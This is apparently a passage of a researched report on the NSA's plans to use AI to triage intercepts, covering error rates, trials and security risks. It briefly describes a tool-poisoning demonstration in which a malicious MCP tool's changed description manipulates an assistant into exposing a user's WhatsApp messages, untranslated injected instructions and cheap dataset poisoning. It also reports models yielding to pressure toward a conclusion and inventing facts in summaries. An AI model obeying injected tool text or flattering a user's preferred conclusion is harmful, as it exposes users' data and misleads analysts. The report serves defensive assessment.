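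For training data gathered from the web, the NSA suggests trusting an item only when it appears on many sites, since an attacker would struggle to control that many. This protects less well with intercepts, because one group may own all the accounts. Evidence the group doesn't control, such as a radar track of a ship described in the messages, is a better test when the agency has it.

False material can also enter a model through its training. *AI Data Security* cites 2023 research on datasets that pointed to expired web addresses. An attacker could often buy enough of those addresses to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. These low prices don't show how a poisoned model would treat an intercept. A tool that learned from analysts' choices would face a more direct risk. A target could send hundreds of dull messages in a certain style, wait for analysts to dismiss them,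 and later use that style for something important.

A group can try to hide a real message by flooding analysts with decoys. If an analyst can read 200 of the night's 10,000 messages, 300 convincing decoys about missile parts could take up all 200. Sorting software can remove copies, but the group can use a language model to word each decoy differently. The software can also limit how many messages the analyst sees from each sender. If the limit is ten, a real message that looks just like the sender's 300 decoys has about a 3% chance of being shown. The decoys may still backfire by drawing attention to the account.

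Attackers can also target the computers. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that they can exhaust a server with legitimate but overly complex tasks, which are hard to tell from ordinary heavy use. Sending long recordings in several languages would take much less computing than transcribing, translating and summarising them. A time limit for each item would reduce the load, but it would also let senders get an item skipped by making it slow to process.

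### The NSA's own advice

The NSA wrote its public advice on AI security for many kinds of organisations, including companies and other government bodies. The advice is a useful standard for judging the agency's own tools, although it does not describe how the agency builds them.

The guidance on agents, which the NSA (2026) announced on 30 April, is the most restrictive. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that searches raw intercepts. It is less of an obstacle to a tool that only ranks or summarises messages, which may be all that Imbordino meant by "triage". The agencies also recommend widening an agent's access in stages. But until security methods mature, they want organisations to prioritise containing risk and being able to undo mistakes over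 efficiency, whereas Imbordino's main argument for AI was speed.

Under the guidance, any search agent the NSA built should have only the access it needs for the task. Otherwise, an analyst who isn't allowed to see certain intercepts could get them by asking an agent that has access, a problem known as the "confused deputy". The designers, not the agent, should decide which steps need a person's approval, such as opening a search on someone new. The agent should cite the source of each key claim.

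The agent should also be unable to change its own logs. An agent can act differently on the same request on different days, so investigators may need the logs to work out what happened. The agencies concede that the logs can be so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to find. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended logging, along with live monitoring and a way to halt an agent.

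The May 2026 advice covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format for connecting models to tools, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The model writes a request, and a server passes it to a tool such as a database search and returns the result. The NSA warns that the protocol spread faster than its security developed, and that it leaves login checks optional.

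In one demonstration, researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a second, malicious tool. Models read a tool's description to determine what it does. The malicious tool had a harmless description at installation but later switched to one that manipulated the assistant into exposing the user's messages.

The NSA therefore advises organisations to run the servers for private data locally, give each tool only the access it needs, and treat every tool's output as untrusted when it enters the next step. The last rule is important for foreign intercepts because a filter that works only in English would miss an instruction written in Persian, which the translation tool would then turn into English for the agent. The software has to check the text again after translation.

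The agency also recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data and keeping the groups apart. This limits what an attacker can reach, but it also makes scattered information harder to connect. In the Ohio case, the company's network records and the thief's email would probably belong in different groups. An agent confined to one group could not solve the case, so the connection would have to be made by an analyst or by a narrow tool that passes along only the server's address.

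*AI Data Security*, from May 2025, recommends recording where data came from and every change to it, in a signed log that nobody can rewrite. An analyst's tool could store the recording, the transcript and the translation as separate entries. Someone who doubted a line such as "he did send the drawings" could then check the audio. The signatures would show whether anyone had altered the file since the NSA stored it, but not whether the speaker was telling the truth.

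The same document advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. A two-line summary of a top secret intercept would therefore stay top secret, and an analyst would still have to write a separate warning for the valve maker in Ohio.

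## False alarms and missed items

A sorting tool will flag some irrelevant messages and discard some relevant ones, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Engineers describe these errors with the four rates below. The example values are invented and based on a collection of 10 million items, 200 of which are relevant.

| Rate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (v) | Share of all items that are relevant | 0.002% |
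| Recall (r) | Share of the relevant items that the tool flags | 95% |
| False-positive rate (f) | Share of the irrelevant items that the tool flags | 1% |
| Precision | Share of the flagged items that are relevant | 0.19% |

Precision follows from the other three. In a collection of N items, vN are relevant, and the tool flags r × vN of them. The remaining (1 − v)N are irrelevant, and the tool flags f × (1 − v)N of those. Divide the relevant flagged items by all the flagged items, and N cancels out:

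precision = rv ÷ (rv + f(1 − v))

In the example, the tool flags 190 relevant items and about 100,000 irrelevant ones, so only about one flagged item in 530 is worth reading. The tool discards 99% of the irrelevant material and keeps nearly everything that matters, but there is so much irrelevant material that the remaining 1% far outnumbers the relevant items. For half its flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only one irrelevant item in about 53,000.

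Many tools score each item and flag those above a cut-off. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more relevant items. In *SESR-Eval* (2025), a test of language models that select papers for research reviews, precision (the share of selected papers that are relevant) rose from 12% to 50% as recall (the share of relevant papers selected) fell. The paper suggests aiming for recall above 95%, because a researcher can easily reject an irrelevant paper later but may never learn of a missing one. *SIR-Bench* (2026), which scores AI agents on security alerts, gives recall nine times the weight of dismissing false alarms. It estimates that experienced human analysts also miss attacks, with recall of roughly 85–90%.

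A fixed number of analysts limits how far an agency can loosen the cut-off. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company's network and counted how many attacks each detector found within a daily limit on false alarms. Simple rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of 100, they found 1%. When the simulated network grew tenfold, the share of attacks found within a limit of ten false alarms a day halved. Imbordino wants to "triage so much more", but analysts could see a smaller share of what matters unless the tools also raise fewer false alarms per item.

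### Adding a second stage

A more accurate but more expensive tool can check the items that the first one flags. Suppose the second tool has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and an analyst needs three minutes to read each item.

| Items left | Relevant | Irrelevant | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sorting | 200 | 9,999,800 | 0.002% | 500,000 hours |
| After the first stage | 190 | about 100,000 | 0.19% | about 5,000 hours |
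| After the second stage | 171 | about 2,000 | 7.9% | about 109 hours |

The price of the shorter reading list is 29 relevant items, ten of which disappear in the first stage and 19 in the second.

These figures hold only if the two tools err independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to wrongly flag an item the first wrongly flagged than any other irrelevant item. Real tools often share weaknesses. If the speech software drops a "not" from a transcript, both tools may flag the transcript for the same reason. On its own, the second tool would wrongly flag 2% of all irrelevant items, or about 200,000. If those included the 100,000 that the first tool wrongly flagged, the second stage would remove no false alarms, and analysts would still face 5,000 hours of reading.

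The two stages lose fewer relevant items when both tools miss the same ones. Of the 200 relevant items, the first tool misses ten and the second, used alone, would miss 20. If the tools miss entirely different items, the two stages lose 30, but if the second tool's 20 include the first tool's ten, they lose only 20.

Two screening stages are likely to miss some of the same items. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods of using one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 225 security alerts that came from attacks. Based on each method's failure rate, all five would have missed about nine of the same attacks if their errors were independent, but they missed 26. Using a different model for the second stage may not help much. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and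 Mäntylä, 2026) found that models largely agreed on which papers to keep, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of that agreement may be about plainly irrelevant papers, so the score doesn't show how many mistakes the models share.

A language model can also be a much worse second stage than the one in the example. In Canale's simulation, a language model removed about 90% of the false alarms it was given, but also 31–44% of the attacks. At those rates, the second stage in the example would leave about 10,000 false alarms and lose 59 to 84 of the 190 relevant items.

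Canale got better results by limiting what the model could discard. A fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when it was highly confident. In three simulated runs, the model, Gemini 4, wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks that the rule left for it to assess, but it wrongly closed four in three new runs. An intelligence agency could similarly prevent a model from discarding anything from the agency's most important targets, though analysts would then have more to read.

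### Tests on comparable work

The NSA has published no error rates for sorting intercepts, but other professions have tested language models on similar tasks. In legal discovery, lawyers search large collections for documents they must hand to the other side. The law firm Redgrave had an AI tool and a human team using older machine-learning software separately review 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert's judgments on a random sample of 1,000 served as the answer key. Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the results in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026). For *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues ran the same AI product on 1,600 documents from a client's past case.

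Systematic reviews summarise all the studies on a question, so researchers writing them often have to screen thousands of titles and abstracts. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* compared 515 prompts on four published reviews. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) covered papers on seven pathogens, including Ebola and Zika. In the security test, Tsegai and colleagues replayed 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity. The model could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to pass an alert to an analyst.

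| Material | What sorted it | Recall | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45,004 legal documents | AI tool | 87.7% | 28.6% | Cormack and Grossman |
| The same documents | Human team with older software | 64.4% | 39.2% | Cormack and Grossman |
| 1,600 legal documents | AI tool | 89% | 85% | Keeling and colleagues |
| Papers for four medical reviews | Llama and Mistral models, average | 83.6% | 18.5% | *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* |
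| Papers on seven pathogens | gpt-oss-120b | 72% | 79% | *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* |
| 1,247 security alerts | GPT-4.1, best of five common methods | 59.6% | about 99% | Tsegai and colleagues |
| The same alerts | GPT-4.1 agents that check each other | 96.9% | 94.8% | Tsegai and colleagues |

The precision figures would be lower for data in which relevant items are much rarer. In the security test, 18% of the alerts came from attacks. The best system wrongly flagged 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. With the same error rates and the 0.002% prevalence of the invented example, its precision would fall from 95% to under 0.2%. The real drop might be smaller, because every alert in the test had already triggered a detection rule, and most intercepts are probably easier to dismiss than those alerts.

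The recall figures depend on who decides what is relevant. In the Redgrave test, junior lawyers reviewed the older software's results and rejected documents they thought irrelevant, while nobody filtered the AI tool's results. Those lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. Cormack and Grossman calculate that the same review would have cut the AI tool's recall to 59.5%, slightly below that of the older software and lawyers combined. Without the lawyers' review, the older software's recall was 97.2%, but it flagged 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection.

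The expert also made mistakes. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that he changed ten of his "not relevant" judgements after reading the AI tool's reasons. Either he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or the tool's reasons had led him to change some correct answers. Analysts who label intercepts for a test would presumably disagree at least as often, since they can't ask the speakers what they meant.

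Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Huotala and colleagues compared eight newer models with seven older ones on software engineering reviews. On a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the average rose only from 0.347 to 0.365. The task itself may be part of the reason, because some of the reviewers' criteria can't be judged from a title and abstract. Results also varied more between reviews than between models, and *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a survey of AI in health economics, found the same pattern. An NSA tool that does well on messages about missile parts might therefore do badly on messages about stolen passwords, so the agency would have to test it on each subject separately.

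How a tool uses a model can matter more than which model it uses. The five common methods in the security test missed between 40% and 70% of the attacks, often because they treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One method dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when they returned at least one. An agent that searched the Ohio thief's email for the valve maker's name could make the same mistake if it found no matches.

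Asking a model to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 errors and introduced 79. Tsegai and colleagues instead designed a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It cost about 11 cents an alert. At that price, checking the 100,000 items left after the first stage of the invented example would cost about $11,000, compared with more than $1 million for all 10 million.

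### Finding out what the tool missed

Analysts can easily count false alarms because they come across them as they read, but missed items are among the roughly 9.9 million that are discarded unread. Reading a random sample of these will probably not reveal any missed items, because relevant ones are so rare.

Suppose a share m of the discarded items is relevant. The chance that a random sample of n discarded items contains no relevant ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a small m, this falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean sample therefore gives 95% confidence that m is no higher than 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons who report operations without complications.

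If a sample of 3,000 discarded items contains no relevant ones, the upper limit on the share of discarded items that are relevant is 0.1%, or about 10,000 of 10 million. That limit is far above the 200 relevant items in the whole collection. Even if the tool had missed all 200, the sample would contain none of them 94% of the time. Analysts would have to read about 2.6 million discarded items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten that the first stage lost.

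Finding one relevant item in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and finding two raises it to about 6.3/n. In a US lawsuit reported on the legal site FindLaw, a company sampled 2,397 documents that its searches had discarded and found two relevant ones. That is 0.08% of the sample, but the true share could be as high as 0.26%. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of legal discovery specialists, gives an example in which the discarded pile could hold from 60 to 810 relevant documents, so recall could be anywhere from 83% to 99%.

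A sample can also mislead if it is drawn from the wrong set of documents. Redgrave's human team used the standard check, sampling the documents it had set aside, which indicated 100% recall. The random sample of the whole collection showed 64%. As Cameron explains, the standard check could not detect relevant documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and those they rejected. For the NSA, that would mean sampling the messages that analysts opened and dismissed, as well as those the tool never showed them.

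Testers could measure recall with less work by mixing in 200 messages that they know to be relevant, such as intercepts from past cases with the names and dates changed. If the tool flags 190 of them, its recall for messages of that kind is probably between 91% and 97%, and nobody has to read the messages it discarded. But the planted messages resemble what the agency already knows how to find. Canale's full system found 61% of the attacks in its main test but only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held back while tuning it.

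The agency could also re-run closed cases, giving the tool only the data analysts had before they solved them. In the Ohio case, the test would be whether the tool ranks the caretaker message high enough for someone to read it. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* similarly tested four models on finished medical reviews, and they kept between 85% and 94% of the papers the original reviewers had included.

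Testing a model on a closed case is unfair if the model has already learned the answer. The comparison of 515 prompts avoided this problem by using reviews that appeared after the models' training data ended. The NSA would have to keep its reports on the case out of the model's training data. Closed cases also contain only the evidence that analysts found, so if they overlooked a second thief in Ohio, a tool that overlooked the same person would still get a perfect score.

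### The SKYNET programme

The NSA ran into these problems more than a decade ago with SKYNET, a programme that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of internal slides that The Intercept published in 2015, describes how researchers started with a handful of known couriers and looked for other people who used their phones in similar ways. The software analysed records of calls and movements rather than what people said. It compared about 55 million selectors on 80 features, including travel and incoming calls.

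The main method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests. The researchers had only seven known couriers. They hid each one in turn, trained the software on the other six, and tried to find the hidden one among 100,000 random selectors, which they assumed were not couriers. With a cut-off that missed half the couriers, the false-positive rate was 0.18%. Adding phone numbers from NSA reports that contained the word "courier" reduced it to 0.008%.

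Across 55 million selectors, even the lower rate would produce about 4,400 false alarms. The 0.18% rate would produce 99,000, the figure that Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported. Nobody knows how many couriers there were. If there were 100, the better version would find 50 of them, and about 1% of the selectors it flagged would belong to couriers.

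The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. Nextgov noted that he often travelled to conflict areas to report, which could produce phone records much like a courier's.

In 2016, Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized the statistics. He said there were too few known terrorists to train and test the model, and that the results would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*. The slides partly address this, since the researchers hid each courier before testing, but seven couriers is still very few. Finding four of seven is consistent with a true recall anywhere between about 18% and 90%.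 The known couriers also mostly clustered together in the slides' analysis, so knowing the other six may have made the seventh unusually easy to find. Couriers for another group might behave differently.

In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, Ball called random forest a good algorithm but said the training data was unrepresentative and the testing inadequate. Jim Treinen, a researcher at the security company ProtectWise, shared the concern about the small training set but thought the software probably only advised analysts, who would make the final decisions. The slides describe the results as preliminary and do not mention air strikes. A false alarm here means that the software wrongly flagged a phone, and the slides do not show what happened to the phone's owner.

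The software ranked people much better than chance. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring selectors, whereas a random 500 would be expected to include fewer than one. The researchers took this as a sign that they were on the right track. But the agency monitors people for many reasons, and the slides do not give the number of confirmed couriers among the 21 or the other 479.

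## Time saved and the analyst's checks

Even an accurate tool speeds up only part of an analyst's task. The analyst still has to interpret the results, talk to other people and write a report, and someone has to check the tool's work. Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole job gains when one part of it gets faster. With checking added, it is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s + c)

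Here p is the share of the original time that AI can speed up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and c is the checking time as a share of the original time.

Suppose a task takes ten days, seven of them spent searching. If the search becomes 20 times faster, it takes 0.35 days and the whole task takes 3.35. One day of checking raises the total to 4.35 days, so the task is 2.3 times faster overall. Speeding up the search further saves little more time. The task would still take 4.07 days with a search 100 times faster than the original, and four days with an instant one.

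Waiting reduces the gain further. In the Ohio case, 16 hours of work and three days of waiting add up to five working days. If a tool did the ten hours of searching and reading 20 times faster, and checking added two hours, the work would shrink to 8.5 hours. The valve maker would get its warning in about four working days instead of five. The analyst could handle nearly twice as many cases, though, by working on others during the waits.

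Some results will also be wrong. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, counts both the time spent on a failed attempt and the time needed to redo it. If the analyst had to redo one ten-day task in five without the tool, the average time per task would rise from 4.35 days to 6.35, so work with the tool would be 1.6 times as fast as work without it. This assumes the analyst notices every failure.

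### Official claims and use at other agencies

A 2.3-fold gain would fit Imbordino's phrase "much more quickly", since two weeks of work would take less than one. Rajiv Gupta's claim of a 10- to 100-fold improvement is much bigger, but CIO Dive reports no task or measurement behind it. AI would have to speed up more than 90% of a job to make the whole job 10 times faster, and more than 99% to make it 100 times faster. Single steps can easily improve that much, as transcription has, so Gupta may have meant single steps rather than whole jobs.

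In June, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a similar claim from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Cutting three months to one working day would be roughly a 60-fold gain, which is possible only if less than 2% of the old work still runs at its old speed. An official there described trying to use AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human, which sounds more like speeding up individual steps than the whole process.

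The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the US military, has been unusually open about its tools. Its chatbot, ChatDIA, runs on a top-secret network. The agency introduced it on a small scale in autumn 2025 and expanded it that December, according to Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator*. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Maverick Era* (2026) credits it with saving analysts "hundreds of hours" of work combining data, but gives no method or number of users. The number of users matters because 500 hours shared among 1,000 analysts would be half an hour each.

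Major General Robert Kinney, the DIA's chief AI officer, also sends teams of three or four AI experts to military commands to help reorganise staff work. This suggests the agency doesn't expect a chatbot to save much time in an unchanged office. Kinney wants to add agents that work together, but said in GovCIO Media's *DOW CDAO, Agencies Enter Top of the Third Inning on AI's Value* that the government was in the "very early stages" of mature AI.

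The DIA's artificial intelligence chief would require a person to approve irreversible actions, such as firing weapons, and allow looser supervision where the agency can accept more risk (DefenseScoop, *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations*, 2026). Triage is hard to place on this scale because an agency can retrieve a message that a tool ranked too low, but only if someone has a reason to look for it.

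Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, spoke in a May 2026 lecture of using AI to translate and to find relevant information in large amounts of data more quickly. Newsday's (2026) account of the lecture gives no figures for the time saved. GCHQ and Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation had already commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study of how to present AI-assisted intelligence to senior officials without losing rigour or hiding AI's role.

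New Zealand has better evidence of actual use because it comes from the country's intelligence watchdog, IGIS, rather than from the agencies. IGIS's *Review report of the agencies use of AI* found that both of the country's intelligence agencies used AI to speed up slow work, such as triaging large or unstructured data for human analysis. Neither relied on AI outputs for decisions. The review suggests that triage is a practical use but doesn't measure the time saved.

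Some officials are more cautious. Paul Damchik, a US Army intelligence adviser, said in November that AI had "really earned its place" in recognising targets and could also speed up research and queries. But he said that automated analysis in the intelligence community "doesn't exist today" and that people had repeatedly overpromised it. Keith Hardiman of the Air Force told the same audience that AI should support staff, not replace them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*.

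### What trials have measured

Most of the controlled evidence comes from cyber security. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit, randomly assigned people to investigate alerts with or without a tool from Dropzone AI, which took part in the project. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises a trial in which Microsoft tested its own assistant on novices. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes another Microsoft trial, of an agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), Kramer, Rosique and colleagues asked Google analysts to summarise past incidents, either from scratch or by editing an AI draft.

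The trial closest to intelligence work used German soldiers. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave them 50 news articles and 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. Half of the soldiers had an AI tool that answered questions, summarised articles and highlighted names.

| Participants | Time with AI | Quality with AI | Source |
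|---|---|---|---|
| 148 people investigating two alerts | 45% and 61% faster | 22% and 29% more accurate | Cloud Security Alliance |
| 149 novices doing security tasks | 25.9% faster | 7% more accurate | *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* |
| 167 security analysts, if they read every email | 11% less, not statistically significant | Fewer false alarms, but more missed attacks when the agent was wrong | Bono |
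| 18 Google security analysts | 250 seconds instead of 310, not statistically significant | Two other analysts preferred AI-assisted summaries in 77% of comparisons | Kramer and colleagues |
| 29 soldiers | Fixed at 30 minutes | Better on factual questions, no clear difference on complex ones | Nitzl and colleagues |

If "faster" here means less time, the gains range from about 1.1-fold to 2.6-fold, and the two smallest gains may be due to chance. The largest gains come from trials in which the tool's maker took part. None of the tasks lasted days, so the trials don't directly test Imbordino's comparison.

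Bono's trial shows where triage can save time. Each analyst received 25 emails. A control group saw them in random order, with no help from AI. A second group saw the emails in a different order, with those the agent had flagged as malicious at the top, and could also read the agent's verdicts and reasons. A third group got the same order as the second but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

AI saved no significant time when analysts read every email. But the real product closes emails it classifies as harmless, so Bono also calculated the effect of having analysts read only the others. They would have found 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, depending on the agent's accuracy and how common malicious emails were. About 83% of the gain came from skipping emails, and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations. This is the strongest measured support for Imbordino's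 plan, because triage is mainly used to decide which material analysts can skip.

The gain also grew as malicious emails became rarer. With an agent of the same accuracy, it was about 3.1-fold when 20% of the emails were malicious and 5.0-fold when about 12% were. But Bono kept the agent's precision at 80% in both calculations, whereas in practice it falls as relevant items get rarer. The NSA might therefore not see an even bigger gain, though its relevant intercepts are probably far rarer.

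Experience seems to matter too. *From Hype to ROI* reports that analysts in Microsoft trials, probably the same ones the survey describes, worked 22–26% faster overall, but experts were about 26% slower on one response task. It also cites a trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025. Experts may already know what to do, in which case reading and correcting a machine's suggestion only adds work.

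One of the Google analysts, most of whom had more than ten years of experience, said that an AI summary worked very well when its facts were right, but took longer to fix than a new one took to write when the model had made things up. When analysts compared unedited AI summaries with human ones, they found that the AI summaries omitted important details in 35% of cases and contained inaccuracies in 42%. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, dates from 2024, and newer ones presumably make fewer mistakes. The analysts also had to read up on each incident first, which may have hidden some of the time saved on writing.

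The soldiers' results suggest that AI helps more with finding facts than with judging them. Soldiers with the tool did better on questions such as how many people the attack had injured, but not on questions that required an argument. Two trick questions, including one about which other countries took part in a US air strike, had no positive answer. The AI search gave a wrong answer to both because it always found a passage that seemed to fit.

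Nitzl and colleagues also note that experienced analysts without AI took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes, and suggest that the tool could save time. The comparison is weak because the soldiers had to stop after 30 minutes and scored below the experts.

AI may save analysts less time in everyday use than in a trial. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 45 security analysts who sent 3,090 queries to language models over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. They mostly asked for help understanding technical data and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves. So few queries probably don't save much time, although an agent that works in the background wouldn't need an analyst to ask.

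### The checks that US standards require

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for US intelligence analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate information from their own judgements and consider alternative explanations. The NSA's reports leave out opinion, so much of this work falls to analysts at other agencies who combine those reports with other material. But an NSA analyst who connects a server, a receipt and a message has made a judgement, and needs to apply the same checks.

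The most basic check is to trace each statement to its source. If an AI draft contains 80 statements and each takes six minutes to trace, the check takes eight hours, which is the full day of checking in the ten-day example. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* explains that an agency can't skip this check because a language model may invent a source or answer the same question differently the next time, and nobody would trust a human analyst who did that. Checking a statement based on a foreign-language message also requires someone who can read the original.

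A real source can still be wrong. In the Ohio case, an analyst can use a link to confirm that the user claimed to have the drawings, but he may have been boasting to his friend. The rental receipt is better evidence about the server because the hosting company had no obvious reason to invent it, though the customer could have used someone else's email account. An analyst has to ask what each person knew and why they might lie, and the answers may not be in the messages the tool retrieved.

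The directive gives probability words fixed meanings. "Likely", for instance, means 55–80%. Analysts state their confidence separately, since they may think a theft is likely but have little confidence in that judgement if it depends on one message. In the German trial, the soldiers with AI gave probabilities closer to the experts' than the other soldiers did, but they were no more confident. They may have sensed that they hadn't had time to read enough.

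Considering other explanations may be the hardest check to automate. The Ohio administrator could have rented the server for a backup, and "the caretaker's key" could be a real key. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models by giving them data with a known correct answer, then pushing them towards a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right without pressure were often the easiest to sway. An analyst who asks a model to show that the user stole the drawings might therefore get a persuasive case even if the evidence is weak. It would be safer to ask what happened, then separately ask for the best innocent explanation.

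Colleagues provide some of this challenge now. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, cites a 2024 study that describes intelligence work as a social process in which people ask questions, share information and consider other points of view. Analysts who take those questions to a chatbot instead may save an hour but may not hear from a colleague who remembers a similar case.

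### "Double-, triple-check"

In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said using the models would always require a human to "double-, triple-check". He was talking about compliance with the law, and although he mentioned "what the models are putting out", he did not promise that people would check whether the analysis was right. DiMolfetta does not report who would check or how much of the output they would read.

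Repeated checks would reduce the time saved. In the ten-day task, a second day of checking would cut the gain from 2.3-fold to 1.9-fold, and a third would cut it to 1.6-fold. The value of the extra checks depends on how carefully people do them, and experiments show that a machine's answer can lead people to accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias.

Bono had the agent call real malicious emails harmless and give a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance (54% against 48%). Analysts seem to have investigated when the agent called an email malicious but accepted its verdict when it called one harmless.

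The analysts' trust in the agent was partly reasonable. Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, and 19 of the 20 emails it called harmless were harmless. On those 20 emails, analysts with AI made about three mistakes, compared with nearly seven without it. With AI, they raised far fewer false alarms but missed the one real attack almost three times as often. For an intelligence agency, that one miss might do more harm than all the false alarms.

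Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reading emails the agent has cleared. But analysts who read them caught 54% of the attacks the agent had missed, and with the product's usual setting they would have caught none. The NSA can't read everything its tools reject, but for its most important targets, catching half the misses could be worth the time.

If three people checked separately and each missed 46% of the errors, about 10% would get past all three. The actual share would probably be higher, because all three would see the same reassuring explanation.

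The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Analysts would therefore be more likely to leave errors alone if they could accept a ranking with one click but had to write a reason for changing it.

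Experts may, however, be less prone to automation bias when they work in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and those workers had little reason to be careful. All four studies that found no bias involved experts doing tasks from their own field. NSA analysts are also experts with a stake in the outcome, but so were Bono's participants, who worked as security analysts and earned more for being accurate.

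It is also unclear how a deadline would affect an analyst's reliance on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

In experiments reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people followed AI advice less blindly if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Requiring this for every item would cancel the time saved, but an agency could require it for a sample. Having analysts do a tenth of the ten-day task's searching themselves would add 0.7 days and leave a twofold gain. It would also reveal some of what the tool misses.

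The AI's explanations are a less reliable remedy because they can make people trust a wrong answer more. They help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone, so a link to the exact line in an intercept seems more useful than a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

Training can improve at least one related skill. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 32 intelligence analysts judged about 80 images each. They became better at telling real pictures from AI-generated ones after training. Spotting a fake picture is different from doubting a plausible summary, so the NSA would have to test such training with its own tools.

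### Enough people to check

The NSA's size is classified, but Nextgov/FCW, citing a 2024 Maryland state document, puts it at about 39,000 civilian and military staff. The 2,000 or so who left in 2025 were roughly one in 20. Nakasone said in October that half of the government's whole national security workforce was over 50, only 10% were under 30, and 13.5% could retire immediately, Otto reported. If the share who could retire is the same at the NSA, about 5,000 more of its staff could leave immediately.

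AI could plausibly save as many working hours as the staff cut removed. If employees spent a fifth of their time on tasks that AI made 26% shorter, they would save about 5% of their total time, which matches the share of staff who left. AI could also free experienced people from routine questions. A security practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said that senior staff have more time for important work when juniors ask the tool instead of them.

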